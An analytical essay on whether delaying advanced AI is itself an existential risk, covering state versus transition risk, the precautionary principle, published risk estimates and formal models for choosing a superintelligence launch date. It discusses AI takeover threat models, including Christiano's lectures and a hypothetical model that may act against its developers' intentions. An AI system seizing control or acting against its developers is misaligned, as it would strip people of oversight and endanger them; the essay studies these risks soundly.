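# Whether doing nothing is itself an existential risk, and when it is justified to take a risk first

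## What counts as inaction, and the terms needed to judge it

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Since the 2000s, philosophers and AI researchers who study it have argued over whether to take dangerous steps with powerful technologies now or to wait when waiting is also dangerous. Their main example is advanced AI. Some think that building it could kill everyone. Others think that going without it would leave humanity open to wars, pandemics and other disasters that it could help prevent, and many believe both. People with each of these views say that doing nothing is itself a risk.

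Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, plans a training run far larger than any before it. The board has to decide whether to go ahead. Campaigners have asked the government to halt the run. A researcher at the company has seen test results suggesting that the new model may act against its developers' intentions, and she has to decide whether to tell anyone outside. If the board does nothing, the company does not train the model. If the government does nothing, the training proceeds as planned. If the researcher does nothing, the government and the public decide without knowing what she saw.

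Inaction can therefore mean not building a technology, not intervening while others build it, or not warning about it, and the slogan leads to a different policy in each case.

| Who decides | What doing nothing means | What "doing nothing is a risk" recommends |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Not building | Train the model |
| The government | Not intervening | Halt the training |
| The researcher | Not warning | Speak out |

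A board member and a campaigner can both sincerely say that doing nothing is an existential risk and want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nations to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, because they expect everyone to die if anyone builds it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". The fatal inaction is governments' failure to act for Yudkowsky and Soares, and a failure to build for Bostrom. The deaths Bostrom has in mind are mostly those of living people from ageing and disease. Humanity as a whole can outlast those deaths, so they are not enough to show that inaction is an *existential* risk.

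Much also depends on the baseline, which is what would probably happen without the proposed step. This differs between a single company and the whole world. A company can decline to build AI by abstaining, but the world can decline only if every capable developer abstains, and some authority would probably have to make them, so "not building" on that scale takes a great deal of intervention. A company that defends its own training run by listing the diseases that would go uncured in a world without AI is using the world's baseline for its own decision. If its rivals are going to train similar models anyway, most of those cures will arrive without it, and it needs another argument, such as being more careful than they are.

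### Existential, state and transition risk

A farmer who loses a harvest can plant again next spring, unless the seed is lost too. Existential risk concerns losses like that of the seed, on the scale of the species. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) describes such risks as threats to "the entire future of humanity". The essay *Stable and Unstable Risks* quotes an earlier wording of Bostrom's, which covers events that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

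The second half of that wording matters for claims about inaction. If humanity survived for a million years but permanently gave up a technology on which most of its prospects depended, it would arguably have suffered an existential catastrophe even though no one was killed. A ten-year pause would not qualify unless something irreversible happened during it. But judging how much potential a people has lost requires deciding what is worth having. Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that defining existential risk by loss of value ties the field to one group's value system, and they would study the risk of extinction separately from the question of which forms of society are good. Their objection applies to the claim that a humanity without superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual work) would have missed its destiny, but not to the claim that without advanced AI humanity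 may fail to stop a deadly pandemic. People who warn against inaction often conflate these two claims.

State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. A family in a house with faulty wiring runs a small risk of fire each year, so the longer they leave the wiring alone, the more likely they are to have had a fire. The risk of an asteroid strike accumulates the same way. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per year, given survival so far. If the hazard rate *h* stays constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. A hazard rate of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over a decade and 9.5% over a century. Real hazard rates need not stay constant, and *Stable and Unstable Risks* separates dangers like asteroids, whose likelihood is about the same each year, from others whose likelihood can change dramatically.

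Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, is incurred once, by passing from one condition to another. When the family has the house rewired, the work itself might start a fire, but that danger ends once the electrician has finished. Working twice as fast would not halve it. A better electrician or better preparation would lower it, and these may be worth waiting for, though the old wiring could start a fire in the meantime.

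There is always some reason to get out of a state risk sooner. But *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, says there is no general presumption for or against postponing a transition risk, because it depends on the particular risk. The entry also suggests that most existential risk comes from moving to new states, since natural risks tend to be state risks, man-made risks tend to be transition risks, and man-made risks are much larger. That inference is rather loose, because man-made risks can also be state risks. The danger of nuclear war, for example, accumulates every year that hostile countries keep their arsenals.

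McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, used rough numbers to work through the trade-off when both kinds of risk are present. He guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) would lower that figure by about one percentage point. He took the total natural risk to be about 1 in 10,000 per century. A year's delay would then remove one point of AI risk and add only 0.0001 points of natural risk, so waiting would be much safer if these were the only risks. But natural risk is the smallest of the risks that count against waiting. Waiting also prolongs man-made state risks such as nuclear war, and it leaves humanity to face synthetic biology and other new technologies without a superintelligence's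 help. McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if the danger from AI is high relative to the sum of the other dangers, and to raise it if not. The structure of this argument is more reliable than its inputs. He got the figure of one point a year by assuming that researchers would need about fifty years to solve alignment and would progress at a steady rate, and he calls his estimates very uncertain.

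It is also unclear how far AI is a transition risk. The EA Forum entry gives it as perhaps the clearest example, and the label fits if superintelligence arrives abruptly and either destroys humanity or ends most other dangers. If instead capable systems spread gradually through the economy and many developers run them for decades, some of the danger will accumulate year by year. The timing of a pause then matters, because a pause that begins after dangerous systems exist keeps the world in a state that already includes them.

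### Where the debate began

Much of the argument comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, drafted in 2006 and published in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. He observed that there are no actuarial tables that assign an AI catastrophe a small annual probability, as there are for asteroid strikes, and he thought this made the danger more worrying. Few people would knowingly press a button that destroys the world, so he thought disaster was more likely to come from a team that sincerely believed the button did something else.

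The case against inaction begins with the "positive factor" in Yudkowsky's title. He argued that a well-designed AI would help people manage molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines atom by atom, but that nanotechnology would do nothing to make AI safe. He therefore preferred that safe AI come first. He also opposed putting off work on safe AI in the hope that others would first find ways to make humans more intelligent, because if that took longer than building AI, the wait could be fatal. He thought stopping a technology altogether generally required unattainable unanimity, whereas a small group could speed up a desirable technology on its own. Two decades later he is a leading advocate of a worldwide ban, which shows that the premise that waiting can kill settles little about policy by itself.

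The debate takes its vocabulary from the strategy chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum entry credits him with the distinction between state and step risks, though it notes some earlier mentions. He reasoned that insofar as state risks are the worry, humanity should want to develop faster, provided it has a realistic prospect of reaching a much safer condition. But he judged the existential state risk of his own time to be low. He thought that an existential catastrophe would be very unlikely if technology stood still for a decade, and that the time might be used to prepare for the steps ahead. So he leaned towards a later arrival of superintelligence on the impersonal view, which also counts the value of lives that may or may not come to exist, whereas the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, favours speed.

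His conclusion rests on an estimate that readers disputed early. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, records a challenge from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect something like 10^22 stars and have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and a star-faring civilisation, called the "Great Filter", must be extremely hard to get past. If that step lies ahead of us, something usually destroys civilisations at about humanity's stage. A runaway AI is probably not the cause, because an AI that colonised the galaxy would be as visible as its makers. The danger would then lie in something that comes before AI, perhaps something nobody has thought of, and doing nothing would be much less safe than Bostrom supposed.

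The argument is ingenious but weak. Life may be very hard to start, in which case the filter is behind us. As one member of the group pointed out, the known dangers, even added together, do not look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation. An AI might also destroy its makers and never leave their planet. The challenge does show how much depends on the size of the background risk.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

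Regulators faced risks from both acting and waiting long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and many of them adopted the precautionary principle. Its weak form is hardly controversial. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The strong form requires regulators to block any activity that might harm health, safety or the environment until its promoters have shown it to be safe, even if the evidence of harm is speculative.

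The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle is useless as a guide because every option carries risks. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until no doubt remains protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. If she refuses to license nuclear power stations, utilities may burn more coal. Applied consistently, the principle forbids granting the licence, refusing it, and leaving the matter undecided. Sunstein thinks people believe the principle gives guidance only because they attend to one risk, often a new or vivid one, and overlook the risks of the course they take for granted.

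The same thing happens with AI. Training a very powerful model might lead to catastrophe, so the strong principle forbids it. But a ban might leave the world without a defence against an engineered plague, so the strong principle forbids the ban too. Anyone who uses the principle to argue against AI assumes, usually without saying so, that not building it is safe. Sunstein showed that a rule triggered by every possible harm cannot choose between options, so his objection does not support any particular option, including building AI.

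Narrower versions avoid this difficulty, and Sunstein later defended precaution against catastrophic and irreversible harms in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out when decision-makers should follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They should follow it when three conditions hold: they have no reliable probabilities, they care little for gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. The outcomes must also be realistic, so a merely imaginable disaster does not count. Most risks don't meet these conditions, so a principle of this kind rules out few options, but it gives a clear answer when just one of the available options could realistically end in irreversible catastrophe.

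Campaigners for a halt to AI development can argue that it keeps more options open, because a government can lift a ban but nobody can reverse an extinction. A defender of Sunstein might concede that this reasoning is sound when delay does little harm. Opponents of a halt have two good replies. The first is that they care a great deal about the gains from AI, which include longer lives for people now alive, so they reject Gardiner's condition that gains matter little. The second is that an existential catastrophe might strike during the halt, or the halt might become permanent. If that danger is realistic, both options have an unacceptable worst case. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, then no longer separates them, and the two sides must compare probabilities again. The claim that inaction is an *existential* risk is therefore important to the argument,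 because it puts waiting in the same class as acting. Those who make this claim owe some evidence that the danger of waiting is realistic, just as those who want a halt owe evidence that the danger of building is.

Anyone judging such a claim has to settle first which inaction the speaker means, and then how likely a catastrophe is on that baseline. The next questions are how large an initial risk (the added chance of catastrophe accepted in order to obtain a capability) would be worth running, whether it is better to run it now or later, whose interests count, and who has the right to take the risk on everyone's behalf. Proponents usually promise a safety capability, meaning a technology, method or body of knowledge that would lower later risk. That promise needs checking, because the capability might replace one danger with another without lowering the total risk. Proponents may add that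 a less careful developer would go ahead anyway, which is a factual claim that sometimes serves their own interests. The researcher with the troubling test results also has to consider whether a warning would restrain dangerous projects or prompt more people to start one. The history of warnings about AI offers some evidence on this.

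## Estimating the danger if nothing is done

How much risk a step adds depends on the baseline, which is the danger if nothing is done. A drug that kills one patient in fifty is a terrible treatment for headaches but a good one for a cancer that kills half of those who have it. For advanced AI, the first two meanings of inaction have different baselines. If nobody builds superintelligence, the baseline is the dangers humanity already faces, plus any that other technologies bring. If some companies build it and governments leave them alone, the baseline also includes the danger from the AI itself.

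### If nobody builds advanced AI

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). They give the chance that each danger causes an existential catastrophe within a century.

| Danger | Ord's 2020 estimate |
|---|---|
| All natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
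| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made dangers | 1 in 50 |

Only the first figure, for natural risks, is based on much evidence from the past. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites work by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who looked at past natural catastrophes and at how long other mammal species typically survive. They put the natural hazard rate below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century, which is close to Ord's figure. There is no comparable record for man-made dangers, so the other figures are judgements. The figure for nuclear war may look low because it covers only a war that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people might not count, since it might leave enough survivors to rebuild.

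McAleese combined the last three lines of the table and got about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. The other lines add up to about 0.3%. So the claim that a world without AI is very dangerous depends almost entirely on engineered pandemics and even vaguer dangers.

Forecasters disagree widely about engineered pandemics. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 at 1%. The median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record on shorter-range questions, put it at 0.01%. For nuclear war, the medians were 0.55% and 0.074%. Although these figures cover only extinction, which should make them lower than Ord's, the specialists' figure for nuclear war is higher. Specialists and superforecasters differ a hundredfold on the largest identifiable danger, so Ord's total should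 not be treated as settled.

Ordinary deaths also belong in this baseline, but they need to be counted separately, because adding them to a figure for existential risk makes that risk look larger than it is. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, ten years without it would mean about 620 million more deaths, though nobody has shown that it would prevent most of them, let alone so quickly. With eight billion people alive, a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths a year. At that rate, ageing and disease make up most of the harm from waiting if only people now alive are counted.

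### If others build it and nobody intervenes

Most estimates for this baseline are much higher. In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave three public lectures on the risk of an AI takeover. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique that made ChatGPT possible, and led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gave the lectures in a personal capacity. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals control what happens on Earth, as people do now, and even a president could not stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would still call it a takeover if everyone survived.

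Christiano said that if people built AI as quickly as they could, in the easiest way, the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he does not expect developers to take the fastest path, but he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. People who repeat the coin-flip figure easily leave out the condition attached to it. For example, Rob Wiblin, the podcast host who introduced the lectures, put the risk at perhaps as high as 50% without significant additional precautions, which covers many more possible futures than an all-out race.

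A government deciding whether to intervene needs to know what companies would do if it left them alone, since they might slow down by themselves. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* describes how Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown and how the heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed. The coin flip overstates the danger of not intervening if companies act on such statements without any law, but it may be about right if competition drives them back to full speed.

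Other estimates run from a few per cent to one in two. Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. This is a stronger claim than Christiano's, since a takeover need not kill everyone. At the lower end, Noahpinion reports a survey of thousands of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% to 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The average was between 15% and 20%, because a minority gave very high figures. McAleese cites older surveys with similar results, including one from 2014 with an average of 18%.

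The survey had many respondents, and they did not volunteer because they wanted to sound an alarm. But knowing how to train a model gives a researcher no special insight into whether AI systems could overpower a government, and all of them answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026. Christiano points out that every estimate, including his own, is an opinion, because there is no quantitative model or set of past cases from which to derive a number. It is therefore better to test a policy against both 5% and 50% than to average them.

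McAleese points out that Ord's 10% figure for AI was based on the assumption that humanity would make a significant effort to reduce the danger, so it doesn't estimate the risk of leaving developers alone. McAleese expects the risk without that effort to be far higher.

### How the danger accumulates

If the hazard rate *h* stays constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe within *T* years is 1 − e^(−*hT*), where e is about 2.718. The formula treats the danger as continuous rather than yearly, which makes almost no difference at low hazard rates.

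| Length of the wait | Hazard rate of 0.003% a year | Hazard rate of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.03% | 1% |
| 100 years | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 years | 3% | 63% |

The lower rate is McAleese's total for the state risks in Ord's table, from asteroids to nuclear war. The higher rate comes from the economist Nicholas Stern, who included it in the discount rate for his 2007 review of climate change to allow for the possibility that later generations will not exist. He did not measure the risk. Still, all the risks in Ord's table total about 8.7% a century, or 0.09% a year if the risk accumulated evenly.

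If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, humanity will more likely than not suffer one within a thousand years. That is a strong reason to avoid permanent stagnation but a weak one to avoid a short delay, since the risk over a decade is only about 1%. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, supporters of the ten-year delay would have to show that it lowers the danger from AI by more than one percentage point. That means removing more than a fiftieth of the danger if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50%, but more than a fifth if the chance is 5%, which is harder to be sure of.

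This comparison favours the opponents of delay in one respect, because it assumes that superintelligence would remove all of the other danger on the day it arrived. It also works against them by assuming a constant hazard rate, when the rate may rise as more people gain the ability to engineer pathogens. If the rate changes, *hT* in the formula is replaced by the area under a graph of the hazard rate over time. Suppose the rate starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every decade. A ten-year wait then carries a risk of about 1.4%, and a thirty-year wait carries a risk of 9.6%, about the same as a century at a constant 0.1%.

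McAleese argued from state risks alone that humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much danger. He did not recommend this, because a safe superintelligence could help people through the transition risks of other new technologies. That is a reason to develop it sooner, but he objected that hurrying leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit. He would prefer to slow the other dangerous technologies too, and to speed up the protective ones, so that AI could be delayed without another dangerous technology arriving first.

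He admits that the necessary cooperation may be hard to achieve. Even without it, he thinks an extra year's delay could lower total risk, though centuries of delay would not. If alignment research brings diminishing returns, waiting another year will eventually add more danger than it removes, and calculations of the best launch date start from this idea. A pause can also add to the danger from AI. If computers keep getting cheaper during the pause, more groups will be able to afford a superintelligence when it ends, including small ones with no safety team.

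### Why stagnation may be dangerous, and when speed helps

Trammell and Aschenbrenner studied how the pace of technological progress affects the chance that humanity ever destroys itself. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. An advance may raise the rate, for example by making pathogens easier to engineer, or lower it, for example by making new diseases easier to detect and treat.

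Cumulative risk, *X*, is the area under a graph of the hazard rate over all future time, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−*X*). That chance is above zero only if the area is finite. The area is infinite if the hazard rate stays at 0.1% forever, or if it falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is time, but finite if it falls in proportion to 1/*t*². Lasting survival therefore requires the world to keep getting safer, fast enough that the area stays finite.

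If technology stops advancing, the hazard rate stays where it is. Unless existing technology is safe enough to make that rate zero, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later. Going back to an earlier level of technology would not solve the problem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924, when the hazard rate may have been much lower. People would then live through the nuclear standoffs and the new biological dangers again, and if the world were reset enough times, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

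Faster growth can lower the total because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. Suppose the world must pass through a stage with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year before it reaches safety. If that takes fifty years, the risk is 9.5%, but if it takes twenty-five, the risk is 4.9%. In general,

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*,

where *A* is the level of technology, δ(*A*) is the hazard rate at that level, and *Ȧ* is the speed of progress there. Doubling the speed halves what each level contributes. People living at the time might see the hazard rate rise sooner and conclude that growth was making the future less safe, when in this model it was making it safer. If the hazard rate will never fall far enough, a catastrophe is certain anyway, and a temporary burst of speed makes no difference to whether it happens.

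None of this gives a reason to expect that technology will become safe, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner find one in policy. In their second model, a planner can reduce the hazard rate by giving up some consumption, for example by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. When people are poor, the planner gives up little because they need the consumption. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rate rises and then falls. Lasting survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

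The gain from speed is modest. In the simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about twenty-five years, and humanity has a 65% chance of lasting survival. Suddenly advancing all technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, and a one-off risk of only 1.1% would cancel the gain. These numbers are illustrative, but anyone who uses the model to argue for faster AI has to explain why hurrying would add less than a 1.1% risk.

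The model also changes once progress itself carries transition risk, the danger that comes from making a discovery. In slides for a talk on the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give the examples of a laboratory at the frontier of virology and an AI whose effects are immediate and unknown. A world that stops making discoveries avoids this danger, so complete stagnation becomes the safest course.

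If development continues, the effect of speed on total risk depends on whether experiments are more dangerous together than one after another. The model represents this with an exponent, ζ, on the speed of progress. When ζ is 1, the economist Charles Jones's comparison with Russian roulette fits. Pulling the trigger faster does not change the chance that any one pull is fatal, though not pulling it avoids the risk. Faster progress raises total risk when ζ is above 1, because experiments done close together are then more dangerous, and lowers it when ζ is below 1.

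In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a good policy response makes speed less harmful, partly because one safety measure can cover several experiments at once. For example, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens protects people against pathogens from every laboratory in the area. But each laboratory has to buy its own safety equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their model gives too much weight to shared measures. They conclude only that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous.

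Advanced AI also fits their assumptions badly. The favourable result for state risk assumes that all technology accelerates together, whereas a race to superintelligence speeds up one technology far more than the defences against it. In one of their examples, safety measures improve at a fixed pace however fast other technology advances, and humanity has some chance of lasting survival if growth is slow but none if it is faster. Alignment research may resemble this if it needs years of thought that more money cannot shorten. However, McAleese notes that alignment research becomes more useful as the first superintelligence approaches, because researchers can work on the methods its makers will use. If so, some of the safety work cannot be done early.

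Trammell and Aschenbrenner's policy results also assume that a planner balances safety against consumption well. Shulman and Thornley, whom they cite, argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even by ordinary standards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that their model is no argument against regulating risky technologies, because growth in the model lowers risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. The model is a much better argument for economic growth in general than for a faster race to build AI.

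### Whether a pause would become permanent

The small loss from a ten-year pause is relevant only if the pause ends. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November, wolajacy (2026) argued that it probably would not. On this account, AI progress depends on Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips) and rapidly growing investment. Investment depends on momentum, the price of debt and market sentiment, so it would be hard to restart once a pause broke that momentum. A pause would therefore probably lead to an AI winter, a long period of little funding and slow progress driven only by Moore's law. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk, and thinks that now may be the best chance to build it.

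Twenty days earlier, Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, had taken the opposite view in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026). She thinks there is little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about the technology if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares those who worry about a permanent halt to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. To her, they seem to trust the present generation to act but assume that later ones will not. She also says their view seems so odd to her that she may be missing something.

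Grace has the better argument about permanence. If Moore's law continues, a training run that takes an investment boom to fund today will cost much less in a few decades, so wolajacy's premises imply a long delay, not a permanent one. AI research has also recovered from earlier winters. A stronger case for permanence would rest on law and public attitudes. Many countries have banned human reproductive cloning for decades and show no sign of lifting the bans. But cloning offers governments and companies no advantage comparable to AI's, and a ban on AI would become harder to enforce as computers got cheaper. A fifty-year pause is still possible, and at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year it would carry a total risk of 4.9%.

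Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can outweigh the risk from the planned delay. Suppose that a ten-year pause has a 5% chance of never ending, and that never building superintelligence counts as the complete loss of humanity's future. The chance of a permanent pause then adds about five percentage points of existential risk, five times as much as the planned ten years. If the chance is 0.5%, it adds half a point. Neither Grace nor wolajacy estimates this chance, though it affects the answer more than most of the figures in Ord's table. The assumption of complete loss is also questionable. A permanent ban on superintelligence would not stop progress in medicine, energy or vaccines, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result about total stagnation does not apply to it.

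Planners can reduce the risk that a pause becomes permanent by stating in the original agreement when it ends, or what evidence would end it. A fixed date guards against this but may arrive before the safety work is finished. A condition such as proof that the system is safe may never be met, and then the pause continues by default.

### Common errors

The simplest error is to set the baseline risk at zero. A campaigner who says that banning AI would remove a 20% risk of extinction overlooks engineered pandemics and the chance that somebody breaks the ban. Supporters of AI make the reverse mistake when they count every death from disease as a harm of delay and assume that the AI that cures those diseases carries no danger.

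Others use a baseline for a different kind of inaction. Suppose a government is considering whether to halt one company's training run. Christiano's coin-flip estimate is for a world in which everyone builds as fast as possible, so it does not measure how much halting that one run would reduce the danger. Most of the danger remains if the other companies carry on. The company makes the same mistake if it defends the run by citing the 63% risk over a thousand years of stagnation.

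Estimates may also refer to different outcomes or periods. Christiano's lectures concern a takeover within three years, Ord's figures are for an existential catastrophe within a century, and the forecasting tournament covered human extinction by 2100. A table that lists all three as "the risk" will exaggerate some disagreements and hide others. An analyst can avoid this by stating the outcome, period and policy assumption for each estimate before comparing them.

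Superintelligence would remove only part of the danger that exists without it. It might prevent most pandemics but do little to prevent wars, or even give governments new reasons to fight them. If the existential risk is 0.1% a year and superintelligence would halve it, a ten-year delay would add about half a percentage point of risk. The other half of the roughly 1% risk over that decade would exist either way.

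## Calculating how much risk to accept, and when

With an estimate of the danger of waiting, one can calculate how much danger from launching is worth accepting. The simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. Bostrom assumes that the average living person has about 40 years left without superintelligence, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live an average of roughly 1,400 more years.

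Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises the average remaining lifespan if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence raised the average only to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

Bostrom's 97% figure is only the level of risk at which launching and never launching give the same expected lifespan. He told a reader that saying more than that could be highly misleading. His table's heading includes the word "acceptable", but he does not call 97% an acceptable risk, and he writes in the paper that its analysis does not by itself support any policy. The calculation leaves out the option of launching later, most people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, and everyone not yet born.

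The calculation also uses an average across humanity. If only a tenth of people received the 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk would be 77%, compared with 97.1% if everyone received them. Doubling the 1,400 years to 2,800 for everyone would raise the break-even risk only to 98.6%. Once the treatment adds many years, the break-even risk therefore depends more on how many people receive it than on how many more years it adds.

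### A launch date that gives humanity the best chance

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can have a bypass operation now, or wait for a better surgeon and risk a heart attack in the meantime. Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites, gives a rule for making this kind of choice about existential risk.

In Binder's model, humanity faces a constant background hazard rate *h* until someone launches a superintelligence. A launch at time *t* is safe with probability *A*(*t*), and otherwise everyone dies. A safe launch also ends the background danger. The planner wants the best possible chance of reaching a safe launch, which is the chance of surviving until *t* multiplied by the chance that the launch then goes well:

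e^(−*ht*) × *A*(*t*).

Each year of waiting reduces the chance of surviving until launch by a proportion *h*, the background hazard, and, if safety research is succeeding, increases *A*, the chance that the launch is safe. The planner should wait as long as the yearly proportional gain in *A* is greater than *h*, and launch when the two are equal. For example, if a launch would have an 80% chance of being safe this year and an 82% chance next year, the proportional gain is 2.5%, so waiting is worthwhile unless *h* is higher than 2.5%.

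To get a date out of this rule, assume that the risk from AI starts at *p* and falls at a constant proportional rate *s*, so that at time *t* it is *r* = *p*e^(−*st*). The chance of a safe launch is then 1 − *r*, and it rises by *sr* a year. Setting the proportional gain equal to the hazard gives *sr*/(1 − *r*) = *h*, and therefore

*r* = *h*/(*h* + *s*).

This is the acceptable launch risk, the highest chance of an AI catastrophe at which the planner should go ahead. The starting risk *p* affects how long it takes to reach that level, but not the level itself. The wait is (1/*s*) ln(*p*/*r*), or zero if *p* is already below *r*.

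Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, while the background hazard is still 0.1% a year. The acceptable launch risk is then 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, and the planner should wait 30 years to reach it. The table shows the results of launching at other dates. Its last column is for the next calculation, which considers the lifespans of people now alive.

| Wait | AI risk at launch | Chance that humanity reaches a safe launch | Expected remaining years for a person now alive |
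|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80.0% | 1,120 |
| 10 years | 7.4% | 91.7% | 1,019 |
| 20 years | 2.7% | 95.4% | 842 |
| 30 years | 1.0% | 96.1% | 676 |
| 50 years | 0.1% | 95.0% | 429 |

Humanity's chance is nearly the same for any wait between 20 and 40 years, so the exact date within that range matters little. Launching at once is a serious mistake, though, because it lowers that chance by 16 percentage points.

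If the hazard rate is 0.003% a year, the figure McAleese got by adding up the better-known state risks, the wait grows to 65 years. At 1% a year, the wait shrinks to 8 years and the acceptable launch risk rises to 9%. A government that expects to lose a war might well estimate that it faces a hazard that high. If it cared only about its own survival, it would then be rational for it to launch a system nine times as dangerous as humanity as a whole should accept.

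### A launch date that maximises living people's lifespans

Binder's rule counts only whether humanity survives. Deaths during the wait do not affect the answer, because other people are born. *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, an essay on LessWrong, observes that weighing those deaths against the danger of extinction depends enormously on how much one cares about people who do not exist yet. Bostrom's timing model, in his Appendix A, leaves out these future people.

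Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after a safe one. A person who faces a constant death rate *m* can expect to live 1/*m* more years, so *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. If the launch takes place at time *t*, the expected remaining lifespan is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *r*)/*m*₁.

The first term is the years people expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Differentiating and setting the result to zero gives *m*₁ − *m*₀(1 − *r*) + *sr* = 0, so the launch risk should be

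*r* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*).

If *m*₁ is zero, this has the same form as Binder's rule, with the death rate in place of the hazard rate. If the starting risk is again 20% and falls by 10% a year, the acceptable launch risk is 19% and the wait is under four months.

The difference between 30 years and four months arises because a typical person's yearly chance of death is 25 times the yearly chance of human extinction assumed here. Each figure is appropriate for its own calculation. Suppose the risk from AI is still 20%, and that one more year of waiting would remove about two percentage points of it. For humanity, the extra year carries a 0.1% chance of extinction, which lowers the 80% chance of success by 0.08 points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. A living person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing the launch, which lowers their 80% chance by two points. That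 almost cancels the gain, so there is little reason to wait longer.

The formula agrees with Bostrom's, but his table gives a wait of 8.1 months for this case because he defines the rate differently. He takes "10% a year" to mean that the risk falls by a tenth over a year, which is a continuous rate of 10.5%, while the calculation above uses a continuous rate of 10%. The extra half a percentage point more than doubles the wait because the starting risk is so close to the threshold. The difference matters little, since waiting either period gains less than a year of expected life. One entry in Bostrom's table looks like a mistake. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, it gives a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for a starting risk of 80%, but his formula gives about 31 years.

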